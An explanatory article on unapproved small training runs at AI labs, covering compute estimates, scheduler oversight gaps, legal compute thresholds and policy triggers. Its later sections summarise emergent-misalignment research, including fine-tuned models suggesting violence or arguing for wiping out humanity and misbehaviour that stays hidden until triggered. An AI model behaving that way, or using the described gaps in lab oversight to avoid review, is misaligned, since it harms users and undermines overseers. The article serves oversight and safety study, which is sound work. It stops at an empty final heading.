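# Unauthorised small-scale experiments at AI labs: why they matter and how labs should respond

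## What an unauthorised small-scale experiment is

An unauthorised small-scale experiment at an AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI models) is model training or testing that a staff member carries out without an approval the lab's rules require, using very little computing power by the lab's standards. Many laws and company policies on advanced models impose duties only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computing work, and these experiments fall far below every threshold that applies to the lab. Their size is not a reliable guide to how seriously to take them, because a run that costs a few dollars may alter a powerful model, and even a harmless run may reveal that anyone with a login can train anything.

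### A weekend run

In this invented case, a researcher in her first year at a lab wants to know whether a new way of ordering training data helps a language model learn. On Friday evening she starts training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using an eight-GPU server that her team shares. The lab keeps a run register, which lists each run's owner, purpose, model, data and approval. She makes no entry in it and asks nobody for approval. By Monday she has found that the idea does not work. Nothing has left the lab's systems, and no other job has had to wait.

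Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces, usually a word or part of one, into which software cuts text before a model reads it. Training repeats one step over and over: the model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Engineers call this pretraining when it starts from scratch on a large body of text. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of two computing clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes what usually comes next. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training rewards success, sometimes as judged by people. Evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, without changing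 its parameters. A run is one job on the lab's hardware that does any of these.

The unit for the computing work in a run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A standard estimate for training is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the hardware does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which gives 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which gives the other 4. (An evaluation needs only the 2.) Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, a report on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, give speeds for training a 175-billion-parameter model that work out at 5.7 to 6.1 FLOP per parameter per token. Engineers usually derive such speeds from a formula of the same family,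 so the match is a consistency check and not independent proof.

For the weekend run, the formula gives 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak speed of one common Nvidia GPU, the kind of chip that does this work, at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Real jobs run well below the peak, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts AI development, assumes they reach 40% of it, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed the run takes 300,000 seconds on one GPU, or about 83 GPU-hours, and the eight-GPU server finishes it in ten and a half hours. Denain and Wu assume a lower efficiency, 15% to 35%, for the Chinese companies they study. The run would then take about 96 to 225 GPU-hours, which would still fit into a weekend on the server. At the rental prices they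 use, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, 83 GPU-hours cost about $125 to $250.

The weekend run uses almost none of the compute available to a large lab. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The weekend run would take less than a fifth of a second if it were spread evenly over all of them. Epoch AI earlier estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 to 400,000 times as much as the weekend run. Legal thresholds are aimed at models of that larger class.

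Suppose the same researcher instead takes a 70-billion-parameter model that the lab already has and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, again without registering the experiment. The formula gives 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 3 GPU-hours, which costs less than $10. This estimate is plausible because, in a benchmark test, Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model in 28 minutes on eight GPUs, or 3.8 GPU-hours, though they used different data and a technique (LoRA) that trains only a small set of added parameters.

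The fine-tuning job takes about a twenty-eighth of the compute of the weekend run, but it is not obviously less significant. The weekend run started from random weights and produced a weak model, while the fine-tuning starts from a larger model that the lab has already trained. If the lab pretrained that model on 10 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the pretraining, a million times what she adds. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that modest further development of a highly capable model can substantially change what it is able to do. A run's FLOP count covers only the compute used in that run, so it is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do.

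### How researchers get computing power

Labs ration computing power mostly by amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) described an allocation that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, with "flex" requests for projects that came up between budget meetings. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research and cited hundreds of bottom-up projects.

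Once a team has its allocation, starting a job can be very easy. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, describe two clusters at Meta with 24,000 GPUs between them. Each group of users has a maximum GPU quota that depends on its project, and users submit jobs themselves with a short script. A scheduling program decides which job runs when, ranking jobs by factors such as the project's allocation and the job's age. A job can last up to seven days, though after two hours a more important one may displace it. The weekend run would go through as a single ordinary submission.

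That description includes no step where someone asks what a job is for. The paper is about hardware failures, so Meta may well have had other checks that its engineers saw no reason to mention. But under the arrangement described, a researcher could have full permission to use eight GPUs without having permission for the experiment she runs on them. She may not notice that these are separate permissions.

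Most jobs on a research cluster are also small. Users of Meta's two clusters submitted about 11,600 jobs a day. More than 90% were smaller than one eight-GPU server, and together these took less than 10% of the GPU time. On the Japanese cluster, which a single project had to itself, 76.9% of jobs ran on one server and used 1.8% of the GPU time. In the Shanghai study, the median job lasted two minutes. On one of the clusters it covered, evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time. These figures date from 2023 to 2025 and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but the pattern is the same at three rather different organisations. A ten-hour job on one server therefore does not stand out by its size, and requiring a committee to discuss every job would stop the work.

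Spending is distributed differently from the number of jobs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that went into final training runs, which directly produced released models such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu give the share as 9.6%. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, and no public figure separates the experiments from the other items. The total is uncertain because it relies on press accounts of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years.

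Newer evidence points the same way but doesn't update the OpenAI figure. Denain and Wu calculated final-run shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, for periods between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, using spending that the two Chinese developers disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate divides OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, but does not break down the R&D half. Anthropic's IPO filing is no more detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use together made up at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

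These shares show that final training runs, the ones the public hears about, are a minority of what these companies pay for. The rest is not necessarily spent on small experiments, since an experiment may occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and the job counts suggest that the large ones take most of the GPU time. A lab that checked only final training runs would leave most of its spending on research compute unexamined, including the weekend run, which would be among the smallest items.

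### Five histories behind one log entry

Suppose someone at the lab finds the weekend run a few days later, as a job in the scheduler's log with no matching entry in the run register. Five quite different sequences of events could explain the missing entry.

The lab may have had no rule against what she did, perhaps because the register covered only runs above a certain size or models meant for release. In that case she did nothing unauthorised, even if a manager dislikes it, and the lab is responsible for closing the gap in its rules.

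A researcher may also break a rule she had never heard of, perhaps because nobody showed new staff the policy document or because the rule changed while she was on leave. Her run still counts as unauthorised, because that depends on what the rules require, not on what she knew. Her ignorance matters a good deal for blame, and it raises the question of how many of her colleagues don't know the rule either.

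Approval can be informal, or merely assumed. A researcher may think she has permission because her supervisor said over lunch that the idea sounded worth trying, because a colleague registered a similar run in the spring, or because she sent a request and took the lack of a reply as consent. The supervisor may think he only offered an opinion, and both may be sincere. Whether the run was authorised then depends on who at the lab can approve experiments and in what form, and some labs may never have written this down.

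She may also have known the rule and bypassed it because the form takes a week, because she expected a refusal, or because everyone on her team skips the register for small jobs. The last reason is awkward for a lab. If managers have watched people skip the register for a year, she has knowingly done what her colleagues do without thinking, and the written rule is no longer the one staff follow.

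Sabotage and private gain differ from unauthorised experiments in their aim. Someone may want to steal a model, run an outside business on the company's GPUs, or spoil colleagues' work, as ByteDance alleged of an intern it dismissed in 2024. Such a person may work entirely through registered and approved runs. Treating every missing approval as a hint of malice would therefore accuse many careless people and still miss wrongdoers who had approval.

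A researcher may start an unregistered run because she doesn't know the rule. If she learns of it on Tuesday and starts another unregistered run on Wednesday, she has moved from ignorance to evasion, although the two log entries look the same. Anyone judging a series of runs therefore needs to ask what the researcher knew when each one began.

### Juniors, seniors and a thin record

Discussions of unapproved runs are usually about a junior researcher, as the invented case is. There are plausible reasons for this, but no published data show who breaks such rules at labs. A newcomer has had less time to learn the rules, and picks up many of them by watching others. She depends on senior colleagues for projects, references and a share of the team's quota, so she may take a casual remark from one of them as an instruction, or hesitate to ask a question that makes her look slow. She also needs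 results early, so if the official route to computing power is long and often ends in a refusal, she may be tempted to use a spare server without approval.

Most of that applies to senior staff as well. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's leadership turned down appeals for more computing power and staff from Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, before he left in January 2026. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI routinely refused flex requests from its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems and which the company's chief scientist helped lead. Neither account suggests that these people ran anything without approval, but both show that senior researchers can face the same shortage that makes a shortcut attractive. A senior researcher also usually has wider access, and fewer people would think to ask whether his runs are in the register. If he also approves runs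 for his team, he may feel that deciding to do a run is enough to authorise it.

No well-documented case of a small, unapproved experiment by a researcher at a frontier lab appears to be public, so this discussion rests on reasoning. The risk does have a name in the security industry. *Unmonitored AI experimentation*, an entry in the vendor Pillar Security's catalogue of AI risks, warns of hidden experiments that bypass a company's controls. It gives the example of a data scientist who runs a language model on a personal virtual machine with customer data. The example is an illustration rather than a reported incident, and its setting need not be an AI lab.

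A lab that finds a harmless unregistered run has little to gain by announcing it, and the researcher has even less, so public reports would be scarce whether such runs happen every week or almost never. Nobody outside the labs can say how often they happen, what usually causes them or how they are usually punished. Evidence on how to handle them has to come from related cases, such as deliberate sabotage at AI companies or rule-breaking in other safety-critical work. Each of these differs from small unauthorised experiments in a way that could matter, most often in the intent or the harm done.

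## What compute thresholds count and who enforces them

The weekend run used about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below all the main compute thresholds in law. The lowest threshold that a large lab has to watch is more than 800 times higher. But these laws apply to models, and they count all the compute that has gone into a model over its history. So a researcher who spends ten dollars fine-tuning a model that is already above a threshold is working on a regulated model.

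### The figures in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a "general-purpose" model poses "systemic risk" when the total compute behind it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. General-purpose models perform a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build them into their products. Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and could affect public health, security or society as a whole. The provider of a model above the threshold, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

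The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. The figure is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify below 10^23. Providers at this level mostly have to produce documents, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

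The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with 1 billion parameters on a large amount of data. The weekend run trained a model of that size on 20 billion tokens and would have needed about 17 trillion to reach the threshold.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The state's law, SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set a federal threshold at this level, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

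| Rule | Threshold | Threshold divided by the weekend run |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | about 830 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | about 83,000 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | about 830,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | about 830,000 |

The EU and California compute thresholds are far enough apart that a real model can meet one and not the other. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training compute was at or above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

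The EU threshold is the most likely to change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the priorities in an internal Commission note. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) leads with later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. As of early December 2026, the EU does not appear to have set a new compute threshold.

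Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and that a member of Congress had published an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Of these measures, monitors inside labs would be the most likely to notice a small run, since they would not have to wait for a model to reach a certain size.

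### What goes into the sum

The EU counts "cumulative" compute towards the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission interprets this as all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly changes its parameters. Pretraining, fine-tuning and the parameter updates in RL therefore all count. If a lab builds a model by merging the weights of several others, it must add the compute that went into each of them.

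The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that a model has generated, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute for samples the lab discarded. If a lab generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the lab needed all of them to find the ten.

A lab may leave several large uses of compute out of its total. It need not count evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also need not count the training of a reward model, an auxiliary model that scores answers during RL. If it trains a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), it can leave out the compute that trained the larger one. It can also leave out failed experiments in making synthetic data, and exploratory research that contributed only what people learned from it.

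The weekend run is exploratory research of this kind. Its compute would stay out of the sum even if the idea had worked and the lab had used the new data ordering in its next flagship model, because only the lesson would have carried over. The compute would count if a colleague had put practice problems written by the researcher's model into the flagship's training data, or if someone had merged her model's weights into the flagship. The lab could then count it correctly only if it knew where the material came from, so a missing entry in the run register creates a small legal problem as well as an internal one.

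Providers may estimate compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. On an estimate of 10^25 FLOP, that margin equals the compute of 25,000 weekend runs, so an unregistered experiment cannot visibly change the figure a lab reports.

One of the two methods that the Commission describes is useful for a different purpose. It calculates compute from hardware use:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of GPUs, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one GPU in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed the job achieves. An investigator who has found an unregistered job in the scheduler's log may not know how many tokens it processed, but she can read off the number of GPUs and the hours. For the weekend run, eight GPUs and ten and a half hours lead back to the same 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP if U is 40%. The share is the uncertain part, and setting it to 100% gives an upper limit.

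According to Orrick, California's shorter definition counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. It includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which matters if developers switch to number formats that the EU's unit does not describe. It has no list of exclusions like the Commission's, so it is less certain how California treats synthetic data or an abandoned experiment. But an abandoned run that trained a separate model is hard to fit into any of the categories California counts.

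### When a small job touches a large model

Both laws take a model's earlier training into account when a lab modifies it. Under SB 53, a lab that fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 operations starts the count from the original training run, so the altered copy is above the threshold from the start. In the EU, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, and to keep the model secure, apply throughout.

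The researcher's second experiment, the 3-GPU-hour fine-tuning job, used a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and her job adds too little compute to cross it. If she had instead fine-tuned the lab's flagship, pretrained with perhaps 3 × 10^25 FLOP and available to customers in Europe, the lab would already have the full set of duties for that model. Her 4 × 10^18 FLOP would not require a new notification. But if her training data happened to weaken the model's safeguards, the lab could not argue that the job was too small for the Act to apply.

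It is less clear whether the law would treat an unapproved job as the provider's act. When another company changes a model, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights. An employee's job on the lab's own servers counts as the lab's act under that test, whether or not it was entered in the register, though a court could disagree.

A separate rule covers companies that modify somebody else's model. In the Commission's view, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission expects changes of this size to significantly alter a model's capabilities or risks. It also concedes that few modifications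 are this large today, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will stay below this threshold.

This rule would matter to the researcher only if she had downloaded another developer's model. If that model had 70 billion parameters and the same training history, a third of its original compute would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 330,000 times what her job used. The one-third rule determines who has to write the documentation for a modified model, not whether the modification is dangerous.

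The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That alone would exclude the weekend model. It would not exclude a flagship that is already on sale, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a company's own use of AI. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites work by Pistillo concluding that the Act does apply to AI systems in internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what this requires in practice.

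### Who counts and who can check

Labs count their own compute. Before a large pretraining run, the provider must estimate the total compute the model will use. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was estimated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the model's compute during and after training, in case later work pushes the total above the threshold.

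A provider whose model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission considers what the model could do without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

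The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, carry out its own model evaluations, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the guidelines specify that the higher of the two applies.

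The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and what data they train on. A second group, which reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models, received questions about safety and security, including how they protect their models against risks from both people and AI.

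A lab that lets any employee retrain its flagship model would find the questions about people awkward to answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If a regulator ever learns of a small unapproved experiment, it will probably be through inquiries like these or an incident report, not because a compute total looked wrong.

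California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, as the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and it allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Failing to follow the company's own published framework is a violation, so a run can matter legally however small it is. If a lab's framework promises that a named committee approves every training run on a frontier model, a $10 job without that approval may breach the framework and therefore the law. This gives labs an unfortunate incentive to promise little, because a lab avoids that risk if its framework makes no such promise.

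New York has given oversight of the RAISE Act to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators chose training compute as a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. Models trained with more compute tend to make better predictions, and better predictions tend to bring greater capabilities, which raise the stakes if people misuse the model or it fails. Compute is also easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. Tests for dangerous capabilities give better information, but they can't be run until there is a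 model to test.

Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models deserving a closer look, makes sure regulators know about them and prompts companies to study their risks. It should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs, and they accept that some models with low training compute could pose significant risks. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it likewise found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

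Two of the arguments for compute thresholds are much weaker inside a lab. The first is that thresholds spare universities and small firms from rules they could not afford to follow, since expensive training is mostly done by rich companies. That is a good reason to exempt a start-up's model, but not a small run at a company with a million GPUs, which can easily afford the paperwork.

The second is that thresholds are hard to evade. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. This holds for someone who trains from scratch, but not for a researcher who fine-tunes one of the lab's existing models.

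Heim and Koessler's own figures show that a little compute can add a lot of capability after pretraining. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements at this stage can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. These figures date from 2024, before labs began spending much more on RL. They also describe serious efforts to improve a model, so they do not imply that a three-hour job will have such an effect.

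Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend leaving this later work out of the count. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, that fine-tuning would barely change the total, and that developers would have to measure again after each of many modifications. The EU and California both chose to count it. The choice hardly matters for a small experiment, which adds little to the total even when it is counted.

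### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejected compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Ansari's summary, she calls them shortsighted because they assume a stable relation between training compute and risk that the evidence does not support. A model can become more capable without more training compute, for example by generating many answers and picking the best, or by reasoning longer before it replies. She also warns that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete.

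Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. It could fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use unusually large amounts of compute when running the model. Ansari suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that the last method might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26.

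Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for. Her criticism would be decisive if a threshold had to sort safe models from dangerous ones, but as a filter it only has to catch most of the models that need attention without too many false alarms, and regulators can change the number as methods improve. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They see more efficient training as a reason to lower the threshold, and a better understanding that certain models are harmless as a reason to raise it. Ansari is sympathetic to Hooker but takes a similar position, calling thresholds a useful pre-screen that cannot regulate AI alone.

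The remaining disagreement is about how legislators should begin, which matters a good deal to them because they cannot see inside companies. A lab's managers can find out which model a researcher started from, what data she used and what the result can do. Neither side of the debate gives them a reason to rely on a low FLOP count instead. A manager who closes a case because the run was "below the threshold" is judging an experiment with a tool meant for choosing which companies to regulate.

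### Triggers in company policies

Labs once set their own compute triggers, at much finer intervals than the legal thresholds. The labs measured "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better methods. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given result, a run that uses it counts double.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published that December, used a twofold increase. A weekend experiment would trigger neither threshold. But Anthropic's policy also required tests every three months to catch progress from fine-tuning and better tools, evidently because the company had concluded that such work could change a model significantly with little compute. A 2024 revision instead required tests whenever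 six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated.

Both companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. The third version of Anthropic's policy, in effect since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' risks, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work. OpenAI's 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework* ties assessments to new frontier releases and substantial gains in capability, including gains in significant AI agents that only its own staff use. It also covers minor updates and distilled models if they prove unexpectedly capable.

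A capability trigger can apply to a run of any size, so in principle it suits small experiments better than a compute trigger, but it works only if someone measures the capability. A lab could program its scheduler to raise an alarm when a run passes a set compute multiple. An unexpected gain in an unregistered model, however, will come to light only if the researcher tests for it, understands the result and tells somebody, and she may have reasons not to.

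OpenAI went further in September 2026 and proposed safety cases before frontier RL runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. The proposal would move the judgement to before training starts, when stopping is easy. It concerns frontier runs, so it would not apply to a researcher's three-hour job. A lab could not demand a full safety case for every job on its cluster, but it could ask for two sentences of justification in advance.

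### A limit on hardware

Some proposals would set thresholds far below those in today's laws. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would put any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s under international monitoring.

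Sixteen H100s make up two of the servers that the researcher used for her weekend run. At the 40% efficiency assumed for that run, they could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A standalone eight-GPU server in an office would be exempt, but any job on a server networked with thousands of others in a lab's data centre would run on a monitored cluster.

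MIRI sets the limit this low to prevent secret progress towards systems that it believes could kill everyone. Anyone who does not share that belief will find the limit extreme, since enforcing it would mean monitoring many university departments and ordinary companies. The draft does show what an outside inspector would need in order to oversee small experiments. A compute threshold for models could hardly work, because the EU's figure would have to be divided by 83,000 to catch the weekend run. Monitoring the hardware avoids this problem, since an inspector who can see the whole cluster does not need to know in advance which jobs are important. A lab can already see what runs on its own machines through the scheduler's log.

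## Judging whether a single small experiment is dangerous

At a lab that already has a strong model, the compute a reviewer calculates from the scheduler's log is a poor guide to danger. Pretraining takes a lot of compute because the model starts with no abilities. Copying the finished model takes almost none, and every job that loads a copy starts with all the abilities the earlier training produced. A job a hundredth the size of the weekend run can therefore modify a powerful model or use it to carry out tasks.

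### Fine-tuning that undoes earlier training

Labs train their models to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can weaken this tendency. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fine-tuning on small amounts of data made models less likely to refuse. Some of that data was harmless, and even LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, was enough to produce the effect. A researcher who fine-tunes the lab's flagship model on a few thousand tidied-up meeting notes may therefore end up with a copy that answers questions the original would decline, and she would not know unless she tested for it.

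In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming tasks with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow task produces bad behaviour on many unrelated ones.

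The original misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the safer figure to quote.

Such a run takes very little compute. In their version of the experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on 5,400 code examples in a single pass. If an example averages 500 tokens, which is a guess, that is 2.7 million tokens, about a quarter of what the researcher used to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model. Training that model on 2.7 million tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour on one GPU.

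### Which models it happens to

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Any fine-tuning can degrade a model a little, so the difference between the two copies isolates the effect of the insecure code. The models completed 240 neutrally worded sentences, and another AI model scored the results. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code had the speaker go after the person with a gun.

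GPT-4o again became misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on this test and 23.1 points on a test of deception. But of the 12 open models, each trained twice with only the random seed changed, just DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once. The effect was generally stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), though this correlation depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

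That result would be bad news for labs, whose flagships are probably among the largest models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, however, when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or discrimination, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of answers showing the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, one of the smaller models, which had also lost some of its general ability. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, came second at 0.306.

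Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned on their test, including the small ones. Bad medical advice is closer in subject to questions about harm than bad code is. Domingues and colleagues also used several datasets of bad advice. Their largest model had well under 200 billion parameters, so they could not have seen what happens above that size.

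The model's earlier history matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict how well it will answer particular questions afterwards. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the two newest models changed least, which might mean that developers have become better at preventing the effect. Qwen3.8-27B may instead have changed little because LoRA did not reach enough of its unusual architecture. None of these experiments used a current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a reviewer at one of those labs has to treat the risk as real but of unknown size.

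Stopping training early often prevents emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code, and in five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. They conclude that emergent misalignment is a preventable result of training for too long. That is encouraging for a careful team with a test suite, but a researcher working alone at the weekend may let the job finish. Stopping early also did not always work, because the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when testers used adversarial prompts.

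A researcher's assurance that she "asked it a few questions and it seemed fine" is therefore weak evidence. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, eight models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on Betley's eight questions, although their tendency to discriminate had risen by 0.18 on the Δ scale. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common remedies all reduced the misbehaviour but left some of it hidden until a particular kind of prompt, sometimes a harmless one, triggered it.

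### Ability gained without much training

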